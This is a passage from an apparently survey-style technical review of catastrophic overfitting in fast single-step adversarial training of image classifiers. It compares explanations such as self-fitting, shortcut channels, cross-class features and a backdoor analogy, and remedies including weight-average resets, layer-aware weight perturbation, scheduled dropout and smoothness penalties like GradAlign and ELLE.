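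They tested the idea by giving FGSM random labels. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck", for example, FGSM computes a perturbation meant to make the network less likely to answer "truck". CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the attack pushes away from the random label, so a healthy network should give that label less than 10% of the time. After a collapse at a perturbation size of 16/255, the network gave it more than 90% of the time. At 8/255, it did so about 40% of the time.

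The perturbation must have had some effect to produce these results. But at 8/255 the network gave the random label for less than half of the images, so the photograph still strongly influenced its answers. Treating a collapsed network as if it were training on clean images may be a reasonable approximation at 8/255 but a poor one at 16/255.

He and colleagues also tracked a label's predicted probability as the FGSM step grew. When they computed the perturbation for the correct label, that label's probability first fell, so a short step caused misclassification, as in Kim and colleagues' pockets. The probability rose again as the step approached full length. In one example image, perturbations computed for other labels also shifted the network's prediction toward those labels at nearly full length. On this account, once the step is long enough to cross the pocket, the network can identify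 the label from the perturbation.

### Removing one channel

He and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that detects the shortcut feature. The first layer of the ResNet-18 has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. They measured how much each channel's output varied over the training images and removed the one that varied most. In a network that had catastrophically overfitted at 8/255, this lowered accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not catastrophically overfitted, removing the corresponding channel lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

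This extends the four-filter result of Andriushchenko and Flammarion to a deep network. Removing the channel only made FGSM effective again. Accuracy under PGD stayed near zero, so the result doesn't show that the remaining channels are robust. When He and colleagues resumed training without the channel, robustness to PGD returned quickly, lasted for some epochs and then collapsed again.

The separation was less complete in a wider network with 16 first-layer channels. Removing one channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points and clean accuracy by 10.4 points, so that channel also helped the network classify unperturbed images.

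He and colleagues intervened on the collapsed network and showed that one channel sustains the collapse. It is less clear whether self-fitting starts the collapse. The random-label score kept climbing over the epochs after robustness had disappeared, which suggests that much of the learning comes after the collapse. The self-fitting account explains why a larger radius makes collapse more likely, since a stronger perturbation can carry more information. It also led them to expect that a better starting point would not prevent collapse at a large radius. When they started the single step from a seven-step PGD perturbation at 16/255, the network still collapsed, although it sometimes recovered for a while. The account gives no way to predict from a natural dataset when the collapse will happen.

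### Preventing and inducing the collapse through activations

A channel's output can vary a lot because of the image itself, so variance is an imperfect way to find the channels that respond to perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, instead compared each channel's output on a clean image with its output on the adversarial version. In networks that had catastrophically overfitted, the difference was small in most channels and very large in a few, and those few were the same across different adversarial examples.

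Switching off these channels made the network classify many adversarial examples correctly with little loss of clean accuracy. Switching off the same number of high-variance channels corrected fewer adversarial examples and reduced clean accuracy more. The test shows that the first set of channels carried the harmful signal. However, the adversarial examples were computed against the unmodified network, so an attacker who targets the modified network might find other perturbations that fool it.

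Their training experiments are more informative because they both reduce and increase the proposed cause. They used FGSM-MEP, a single-step method that starts each perturbation from a running average of earlier ones and collapses at 12/255. A strong enough penalty on activation differences at one point in the network prevented the collapse, but the same penalty at four other points did not. At 8/255, where training was normally stable, increasing the differences in selected channels caused a collapse.

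Large activation differences can cause a collapse, and suppressing them in the right place can prevent one. But an adversarial perturbation has to change activations to fool a network, so a penalty on that change also encourages robustness directly, and its success doesn't prove that the network was using the perturbation to predict labels. The collapse induced at 8/255 is better evidence, although it also required a deliberate change to the training objective and gives little indication of which images would produce large differences without that change.

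### Features shared between classes

Another proposal concerns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studied these features mainly to explain robust overfitting. A wheel helps a network tell a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck". Once training has made the loss small, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. It then loses information that would have helped it classify new images.

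Their measure uses the network's last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. For each class, they averaged these products over adversarial versions of its test images to get a vector of each feature's contribution. They then computed the cosine between the vectors of every pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes, the maximum is 90. A higher total means the network uses more shared features.

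In PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the total was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. In single-step training, it also rose until the best checkpoint, but fell to 2.1 after the collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that the loss of shared features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting.

The evidence shows only that the drop in shared features and the collapse occur together. Wei and colleagues did not restore or remove shared features to test whether this prevented or caused the collapse. They computed the total on adversarial examples, nearly all of which a collapsed network misclassifies, so the collapse itself could change the total. Ordinary training also produces much lower totals than adversarial training. A low total after the collapse may therefore be another sign that the network has returned to something like ordinary training, as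 in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments.

The explanation also doesn't distinguish single-step from multi-step training. Wei and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that adversarial training drops shared features once the radius exceeds a threshold, but the proof assumes that the attack finds the worst perturbation. In their PGD runs at 16/255, the total for shared features fell from 17.5 to 8.4, while robust accuracy fell only from 31.3% to 28.1%. A network can lose many of its shared features without collapsing, so knowing which features a dataset's classes share would not be enough to predict a collapse.

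### The comparison with backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images and gives them a label of their choice. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger but predicts the attacker's label on images with it. A related technique adds perturbations to every training image but keeps the correct labels. The network learns to classify images by the perturbations instead of their content, so it performs badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weaker form of the same thing, with FGSM generating the triggers during training.

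If so, FGSM perturbations for images of the same class should share something that identifies the class. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty that pushed individual perturbations away from their class average. In their experiments at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalty prevented the collapse of both RS-FGSM and FGSM-MEP. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RS-FGSM's final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.00% to 14.76%.

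They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but some of their other measurements fit that explanation poorly. The perturbations for different classes overlapped after the collapse, when triggers should be most distinct. Zhao and colleagues accept that the class-specific part of the perturbation is marginal in FGSM-MEP networks. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions for them were more alike. A shared trigger would explain the similar predictions, but it should also make the perturbations more similar.

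### Repairing a collapsed network

The comparison with backdoors suggested a practical test. Defenders often remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the network on clean images, so Zhao and colleagues tried the same on networks that had collapsed at 16/255. They gave each one a single epoch of fine-tuning on clean images and compared several ways of doing it. The table shows how many of three runs were stable:

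| Repair | RS-FGSM | FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Train all layers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Train only the first layers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reset and freeze the first layers, train the rest | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reset the first layers, then train all layers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with a limit on how far the weights move | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning all layers on clean images left RS-FGSM networks with a final accuracy of 21.75% under 50-step PGD and 15.11% under AutoAttack, compared with zero on both without it. But Zhao and colleagues warn that fine-tuning helps only temporarily and that catastrophic overfitting tends to return.

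Fine-tuning on clean images repaired the collapsed network, which suggests that the FGSM perturbations were keeping it collapsed, as in both the self-fitting and backdoor accounts. If the perturbations had no effect after the collapse, the network would already have been training on what amounts to clean images, and another epoch of them should have changed little. A different learning rate during fine-tuning could also have contributed to the repair.

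The repair does not favor the backdoor account over other explanations. Li and colleagues restored collapsed networks with a few batches of PGD, and He and colleagues did so by removing a channel and continuing to train. In both cases the network could collapse again. A collapsed network is evidently easy to restore, but the conditions that led to the collapse remain when single-step training resumes.

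The penalty and the repairs intervene on perturbations and weights that training has already produced, so they don't explain why a given dataset would lead FGSM to create triggers. The backdoor account therefore cannot predict when natural images will cause a collapse. Nobody has yet extracted a trigger from a collapsed network and used it to make a healthy one collapse. Zhao and colleagues name this as an open question, and a positive result would be much more direct evidence for the account than the resemblance to backdoors.

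## What happens in the weights, and remedies that act on them

One epoch on clean images can restore a collapsed network for a while, which suggests that its weights lie close to robust ones. Pan measured what lies between the two, using a running average of the weights that the benchmark's training procedure already keeps. After every batch, this exponential moving average (EMA), w̄, moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights w:

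$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

The weight average is a second copy of the network that trails the first by roughly 2,000 batches, or about five epochs, and it does not influence training.

### A flat path from robust to collapsed weights

During the collapse of a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, Pan saved the current and averaged weights every 100 batches. The current weights lost most of their robustness, while the averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10, but only with recomputed normalisation statistics. With outdated statistics, the averaged weights did no better than chance.

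The slow update explains much of this. Even 600 batches after a collapse, about 74% of the average still comes from weights from before the collapse. Over longer periods, the average often collapses too. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's logs, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in four runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights.

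Pan then took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and moved in a straight line from one to the other:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w)$$

Each path runs from the averaged weights (α = 0) to the current ones (α = 1). Pan generated new FGSM examples at every point, so the loss measured there is the training loss for those weights. It changed by no more than 7.5% along any of the 12 paths. On the six paths that end in collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell from about 45% to between 10% and 14%, a relative loss of 69 to 77%. The steepest part of the fall began 60 to 80% of the way along. Training loss was no lower at the collapsed end than at the averaged end.

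### The argument that no force pulls the weights back

Pan calls a direction in weight space "blind" if moving along it barely changes the training objective but destroys robustness. A gradient step changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate, so its component along a direction v is −η⟨∇L, v⟩. If the objective is nearly flat along v, this component is close to zero. Training therefore does little to reverse a displacement along v, and noise from random batches can carry the weights further. Pan adds that averaging cancels such noise, so replacing the weights with their average should restore robustness with little increase in training loss.

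Pan presents these steps as informal propositions, and the one about averaging is inconsistent. It assumes that the displacement is stationary (fluctuating around a fixed point) but also that it grows with training time. If the displacement is stationary with variance σ², averaging over T steps reduces its expected square to about σ²/T. But if the weights follow a random walk and reach an expected squared displacement of σ²T, the average over the whole walk still reaches about σ²T/3. Averaging a random walk therefore delays the drift but doesn't cancel it, which fits the late collapses of the averaged weights in the benchmark's logs.

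Random drift also does not explain why the collapse came so quickly and at nearly the same epoch with all three seeds. Undirected noise among 11 million weights would be unlikely to produce the same failure so quickly and consistently. Pan accepts that drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, and assumes unbiased drift only for a different method with extra penalties. But the interpolation measurements come from plain FGSM, so the evidence for a flat path and the argument for unbiased drift apply to different training methods.

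Pan's suggested example of a blind direction is a change to the last layer that raises the score of the correct class further above the others without changing any prediction. With two classes and a score margin m, the slope of the cross-entropy loss has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.00005 at m = 10. At large margins the loss barely changes, and short attacks stall. However, Pan's runs use label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence and so raises the loss when margins grow too large. The objective in those runs would counteract this particular drift.

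### Does the training loss reward the collapse?

Other measurements suggest that the collapse lowers the training loss considerably. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* found that the jump in FGSM accuracy also occurs on the training images. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several single-step methods at 16/255. The loss on adversarial training examples dropped sharply at the collapse, while the loss on clean images changed only slightly. The loss can also start to shift before the collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorted the adversarial examples in an RS-FGSM run by their loss. Most examples began with losses between 1 and 3.5, and the number below 0.5 grew gradually until the collapse.

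Two features of Pan's measurement could hide such a gain. One is label smoothing, which Pan set to 0.4. Under the standard definition, the target for a CIFAR-10 image is then 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the others, and the loss cannot fall below 1.44. If the loss is 1.8, it can fall by at most 0.36, so a change of 7.5%, or 0.135, is more than a third of the possible improvement.

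The other is the starting point, because Pan's paths begin at the averaged weights, which training never visited. Averaged networks often have a lower loss than the individual weights behind them, so a collapsed network could have the same loss as the average and still have a lower loss than the weights from 100 batches earlier.

The interpolation is good evidence that no barrier of high loss separates robust weights from collapsed ones, but weaker evidence that the training loss favors neither. Measuring the loss, without label smoothing, along a straight line between the current weights just before and just after the collapse would help to settle whether the loss drives the collapse or merely allows it. In either case, the loss does little to push gradient descent back toward robust weights.

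### Resetting the weights to their average

Training doesn't recover from catastrophic overfitting on its own, so Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average. At the end of each epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and resets the weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far. Training then continues, with at least three epochs between resets and at most five resets in total. Wong and colleagues had used a similar signal to stop training, whereas a reset lets the run finish its schedule.

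The rule needs a training method whose average stays robust, so Pan built one. It trains on the labels of clean images and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and adversarial versions. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. At ε = 8/255, the combination gave these results:

| Dataset | Runs | AutoAttack accuracy | Runs with a reset |
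|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 20.47 ± 0.11% | 0 |

These were the highest scores among the single-step methods in Pan's comparison. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered, so the scores are due entirely to the underlying method.

On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the rule collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and no run with it did. Only one of the two prevented collapses can be attributed to the rule. In the other collapse, accuracy on held-out images stayed high to the end, so a rule based on that accuracy could not have triggered a reset. When Pan repeated that seed with the rule, the run did not collapse and was never reset, so the difference probably came from the procedure using different random numbers. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent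 with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

The single rescue is convincing in itself, because Pan varied the response on the same seed:

| Response | Final AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reset after a drop of 8 points | 50.61% |
| Reset after a drop of 10 points | 7.94% |
| Reset at epoch 18, whatever the accuracy | 49.99% |

The fixed reset shows that restoring the average saves the run, while detection only supplies the timing. That timing matters, because with a threshold of 10 points the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included collapsed weights. Pan chose 8 because accuracy in healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. Setting the threshold too low seems safer than setting it too high. At 3 points the rule made several unnecessary resets, but the three runs still scored between 49.9% and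 50.5%.

The rule fails on plain FGSM training. The run ended at 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark result from keeping the best averaged checkpoint. Without a limit, the rule triggered 68 resets in 100 epochs, each returning the network to an average that was itself losing robustness.

### Other uses of averaged weights

Pulling the weights towards an average is an older idea. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues proposed "weight centralisation", which penalises the distance between the current weights and the mean of several earlier sets of weights. They reasoned that training is stable at first, so earlier weights are a safe centre. Pan also tried a continuous pull, but it worked less well than the reset. A weak pull failed on one of five seeds, and one 2.5 times as strong reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 8.15%. The pull's strength depended on how far the average's predictions differed from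 those on adversarial images, and in the failed run this difference stayed too small to activate the pull.

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* keeps bad weights out of the average instead. In its 110-epoch RS-FGSM run on CIFAR-10, both the network and the ordinary average of its weights ended with no robustness. The paper's method compares accuracy on each batch's adversarial images with accuracy on the clean versions, and skips that update to the average if the two are too close, because the attack has probably failed. The selective average reached 46.5% under AutoAttack and added one minute to a 51-minute run. The method does not repair the weights being trained, so if they collapse for good, the average stops changing, much as in early stopping.

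Averaging adds less once something else has prevented the collapse. The paper combines it with a Lipschitz penalty, which discourages the network's outputs and internal features from changing much relative to the size of the perturbation, and with Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image. The authors tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
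|---|---|---|
| Single-step training with a random start | 42.37% | 51 |
| With the Lipschitz penalty | 48.05% | 73 |
| With the penalty and Cutout | 48.63% | 80 |
| With the penalty and selective averaging | 48.80% | 74 |
| With all three | 49.22% | 81 |

The penalty accounts for nearly six points and averaging for less than one, although averaging takes almost no extra time.

### Which layers change

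In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the collapse layer by layer. They trained an 18-layer network with RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, and measured how much the loss changed. The early layers were the least sensitive at peak robustness. They were the first to become sensitive as the network collapsed, and the most sensitive afterwards. The largest singular values of their filters, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

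Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Removing small weights made almost no difference. Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM from 26% to about 4% and raised accuracy under PGD from about zero to 2.65%. The same deletion in late layers had less effect. They conclude that large early weights form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which resist single-step attacks without making the network robust, and that dependence on these shortcuts triggers the collapse.

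The deletions show that those weights sustain the resistance to FGSM, much as He and colleagues found for one first-layer channel. The deletions are weaker evidence about what triggers the collapse, because Lin and colleagues deleted the weights after it had happened and recovered very little robustness.

Pan found the largest total change in late layers. Eight weight tensors in the last two stages of the network accounted for 58% of the squared difference between weights before and after the collapse. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues, because those stages hold about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so a uniform change would also fall mostly there. Pan's intervention, which returned the most-changed tensors to their earlier values, is more informative. It raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage in that network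 was too widespread to undo in a few layers. Pan trained at half Lin and colleagues' radius, which may explain some of the difference.

### Disturbing or limiting large weights

To break up the shortcuts, Lin and colleagues perturb the weights during training as well as the images. The backward pass that gives the FGSM direction can also supply a gradient for the weights. Their method, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), moves each layer's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and then makes the usual training update. The distance for layer l of L is proportional to

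$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

where β sets the overall strength. In an 18-layer network, the second layer gets 35% of the first layer's perturbation, the fifth 17% and the last under 1%. The perturbations stay in the weights and accumulate. An older method that removes them after each update did not prevent the collapse.

LAP added 7% to training time. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed as follows:

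| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plain FGSM with LAP | 41.24% | 15.17% | 7.12% |
| RS-FGSM | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM with LAP | 43.14% | 15.69% | 8.04% |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 18.58% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM with LAP | 44.97% | 19.55% | 8.85% |
| PGD-10 | 46.37% | 21.98% | 10.88% |

LAP therefore works on plain FGSM, where Pan's reset fails. Its drawback is that β needs tuning. For RS-FGSM, the best value rose from 0.002 at 8/255 to 0.3 at 32/255. The layer weighting also mattered, since perturbing only the first layer did not stop the collapse and perturbing all layers equally greatly reduced clean accuracy. Perturbations in random directions also prevented the collapse, with 11.22% accuracy at 16/255, so a remedy does not have to target the shortcuts precisely.

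In 2026, Zhao and colleagues also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and penalised them directly. For a weight w in a layer with mean absolute weight m, the penalty is approximately

$$e^{|w-m|/m\;-\;10}\;|w-m|$$

The exponential factor is about 0.0001 for a weight of twice the mean and 2.7 for one of twelve times the mean, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM with this penalty stayed stable in all three runs and reached 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as with LAP. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping outliers at the same threshold helped only temporarily. Because clipping removes the outliers directly, its failure suggests that they are not the only cause of collapse.

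Two other proposals restrict how the weights move. *ZeroGrad* attributes the collapse to sudden large updates and suggests clipping the weight gradients. *Subspace Adversarial Training* lets the weights move only within a low-dimensional subspace extracted from the run's earlier trajectory, and finds that this keeps gradients from growing too large.

### Dropout with a schedule

Dropout sets a random subset of a network's internal outputs to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Earlier researchers had tried it in single-step training and seen little benefit. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) argued that those researchers had used dropout in too few places, usually only after the fully connected layers near the output.

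Vivek and Babu based their diagnosis on the ratio of the loss on FGSM examples to the loss on the same images without the attack. In single-step training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then dropped below 1 after about 2,000 batches, which meant that FGSM was making images easier for the network. As the ratio began to fall, the network's loss on adversarial examples from a separate, normally trained network began to rise. They concluded that the network was overfitting to its own single-step examples.

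They placed dropout after every non-linear layer and reduced it steadily during training. At step t of T, the probability of zeroing an output is

$$p_t = \max\left(0,\; P\left(1-\frac{t}{rT}\right)\right)$$

The CIFAR-10 runs used P = 0.5 and r = 0.5 over 100 epochs, so the dropout probability was 50% at the start, 25% at epoch 25 and zero from epoch 50. The network reached 45.66 ± 1.26% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.09% for FGSM training without dropout and 47.23% for PGD training. An epoch took 187 seconds, compared with 159 for FGSM training and 820 for PGD training. The gap to PGD training was wider on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, where accuracy under 40-step PGD was 69.51% with scheduled dropout and 75.18% with PGD training.

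The CIFAR-10 network stayed robust through 50 epochs without any dropout, so the method may act early, before the network comes to depend on a few internal features. Vivek and Babu checked that longer PGD attacks did little more damage and that PGD with a large enough radius reduced accuracy to zero, as it should if the gradients are not misleading. But their tests predate AutoAttack. They also trained at only one radius per dataset, so they did not test whether scheduled dropout would prevent collapse when training at 16/255, where Lin and colleagues' weight perturbations still worked.

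## Penalties that keep the loss smooth around each image

Weight perturbation and dropout change the loss around an image only indirectly. A penalty can act on it directly, by adding a term R to the loss that training minimises:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\,R(\theta,x,y)$$

R is large when the network changes too abruptly near the image, and λ sets R's weight. Some penalties compare gradients at two points, while others compare loss values or the network's outputs. Comparing gradients is slow, but penalties that compare outputs have performed worse at large radii.

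### Forerunners: CURE and LLR

The first of these penalties predate the revival of single-step training, and their inventors wanted them to replace adversarial training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved, and tested whether low curvature alone makes a network robust.

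The squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H add up to the average of ‖Hz‖² over random normal directions z, so penalising that average flattens the loss in every direction. There is no need to compute H, because the difference between the gradients at x + hz and x is approximately hHz. Averaging over many directions would still take many backward passes, so they used only the direction of the gradient's sign, where curvature tends to be high. The penalty, curvature regularisation (CURE), is

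$$R_{\text{CURE}}=\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}$$

Fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-18 with the penalty for 20 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network, accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients and 41.1% under a long PGD attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness.

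Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error of the straight-line approximation itself. Their measure is the largest error anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

The change in loss at any point is the linear part plus this error, so it can't exceed |δ⊤∇L(x)| + γ. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) adds both terms, evaluated at the point with the largest error, to the clean loss. In the earlier example where the loss changed by 0.06t − 0.01t², the error after eight brightness levels is 0.64, so LLR would penalise the network heavily even though the full FGSM step lowered the loss.

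On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide residual network trained with LLR kept 51.13% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training and 45.43% for CURE. Qin and colleagues, who ran these tests, found that γ was around 10 in networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more.

LLR has the disadvantage of needing its own iterative search to find the worst point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that it takes about as much computation as PGD training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* also penalises the linear approximation error, and combines the penalty with a rescaled attack step.

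### GradAlign and the cost of differentiating twice

GradAlign keeps FGSM training and adds a penalty on gradient misalignment:

$$R_{\text{GradAlign}}=1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

where η is uniform random noise in the box. It needs no search for a worst point, but it is still slow because the penalty already contains derivatives. To update the weights, training has to work out how each weight affects the image gradients, which means differentiating a second time. For a toy loss L = w²x², the image gradient is 2w²x, and the update needs the derivative of that with respect to w, 4wx. In a deep network, the software must keep the intermediate results of the backward pass as well as the forward pass, and then backpropagate through both. This is called double backpropagation.

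Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with GradAlign took three times as long as FGSM training. Judging by the number of forward and backward passes, PGD-2 takes only one and a half times as long as FGSM. In Kim and colleagues' runs, GradAlign took longer than PGD-7. In You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025), training a ResNet-18 took 3.02 hours with GradAlign and 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD.

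GradAlign does prevent the collapse, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it on CIFAR-10 with two other gradient penalties, each added to FGSM training. The figures are accuracies under PGD-50-10 over five seeds, without early stopping:

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM with a penalty on gradient length | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
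| FGSM with CURE | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

At 8/255 there is little reason to use GradAlign, since PGD-2 is faster and slightly more robust. At 16/255 PGD-2 becomes unstable, and adding GradAlign raises its accuracy to 29.80%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better than the other two penalties because it does not depend on the length of the gradients. Halving every gradient cuts the CURE penalty to a quarter without making the loss any straighter, but it does not change the angle between gradients, which is what GradAlign penalizes.

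They also trained at 24/255 and 32/255 and saw no collapse with any of three seeds. At 24/255, robust accuracy was 17.07% and clean accuracy only 41.80%. At 32/255, robust accuracy was 12.93% and clean accuracy only 23.07%. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on both measures. They present the run at 32/255 as a sanity check with no practical use.

The GradAlign penalty barely improved robustness when used without FGSM examples. A loss can be perfectly linear around an image and still rise steeply, so a small change to the image can still change the predicted label.

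GradAlign's penalty weight λ also has to grow with the radius. On CIFAR-10, the best λ was 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. At 16/255, values between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, while some runs with smaller values collapsed.

### ELLE: checking three loss values

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoided double backpropagation by using only loss values. If the loss is linear in the box, its value at any point between two others is the weighted average of their losses. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points x_a and x_b in the box and a random point between them, x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, and penalises the squared difference from that average:

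$$R_{\text{ELLE}}=\big[L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\big]^2$$

To see what this measures, take a one-pixel image with loss L(t) = t². Substituting c = (1 − α)a + αb and expanding gives

$$c^2-(1-\alpha)a^2-\alpha b^2=-\alpha(1-\alpha)(a-b)^2$$

With a = 1, b = 5 and α = 0.25, the middle point is c = 2. The loss there is 4, but the weighted average of the losses at a and b is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 25 = 7. The error is −3, which matches the formula, and the penalty is 9. The penalty would be zero for any straight-line loss, however steep.

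The same calculation works for any smooth loss, using a Taylor expansion around x_c. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

$$-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b)$$

plus terms of third order and higher. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along random directions without computing a single gradient for the penalty. In networks built from rectified linear units, the class scores are piecewise linear in the image, so the error comes from the kinks between the pieces and from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss as a function of the scores.

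For the loss t², the penalty of Abad Rocamora and colleagues averages 8ε⁴/225 over all points and values of α. Doubling the radius makes it 16 times as large for the same curvature, while GradAlign's penalty grows only about fourfold as long as the angle between gradients is small. This may be why Abad Rocamora and colleagues could use one λ across radii on each dataset, whereas GradAlign needed a λ ten times as large at 16/255 as at 8/255.

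ELLE adds three points per image, each with a forward and a backward pass. Each batch therefore needs five forward and five backward passes, compared with two of each for FGSM, so training should take about 2.5 times as long. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured only 6.29 minutes for a ResNet-18 run, compared with 5.06 for FGSM and 15.89 for GradAlign. A fast processor can handle the extra points partly in parallel if the network is small enough. On a wide residual network and a different processor, You and Lee measured 8.49 hours for the adaptive version of ELLE, about 2.5 times the 3.44 hours for N-FGSM, which needs the same passes as FGSM. The extra points also take up memory.

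The adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. It starts with λ = 0 and raises λ to its maximum whenever the linearity error exceeds the average of its past values by more than two standard deviations. λ then shrinks by 1% per batch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adaptive schedule raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.78% to 44.32%, close to GradAlign's 44.66% in the same experiments.

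ELLE is sensitive to the choice of λ, even within the recommended range of 4,000 to 20,000. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed at some radii with λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, while with λ = 100,000 it was stable but less robust at small radii. On SVHN, it still collapsed with λ = 10,000, and 20,000 was the smallest tested value that worked. One of three ELLE runs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 also appears to have collapsed in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which is another reason to check λ in each new training setup.

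ELLE also depends on training with FGSM examples. On SVHN at 12/255, the penalty without them gave 5.07% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 32.17% for the full method.

### Keeping the outputs constant

A third group of penalties compares the network's outputs. Guided adversarial training (GAT) penalises the squared distance between the outputs at an image and at a perturbed version of it:

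$$R_{\text{GAT}}=\|f(x)-f(x+\eta)\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the list of class scores. This formula follows Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who take η to be noise that moves each pixel by +ε or −ε. GAT also adds an output-difference term to the attack's objective, to give the single step a better direction. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), which introduced GAT, reports much higher robustness with GAT than with RS-FGSM on two networks. It also reports that the improved attack helped single-step training more than multi-step training, and argues that the attack's strength is what limits single-step training.

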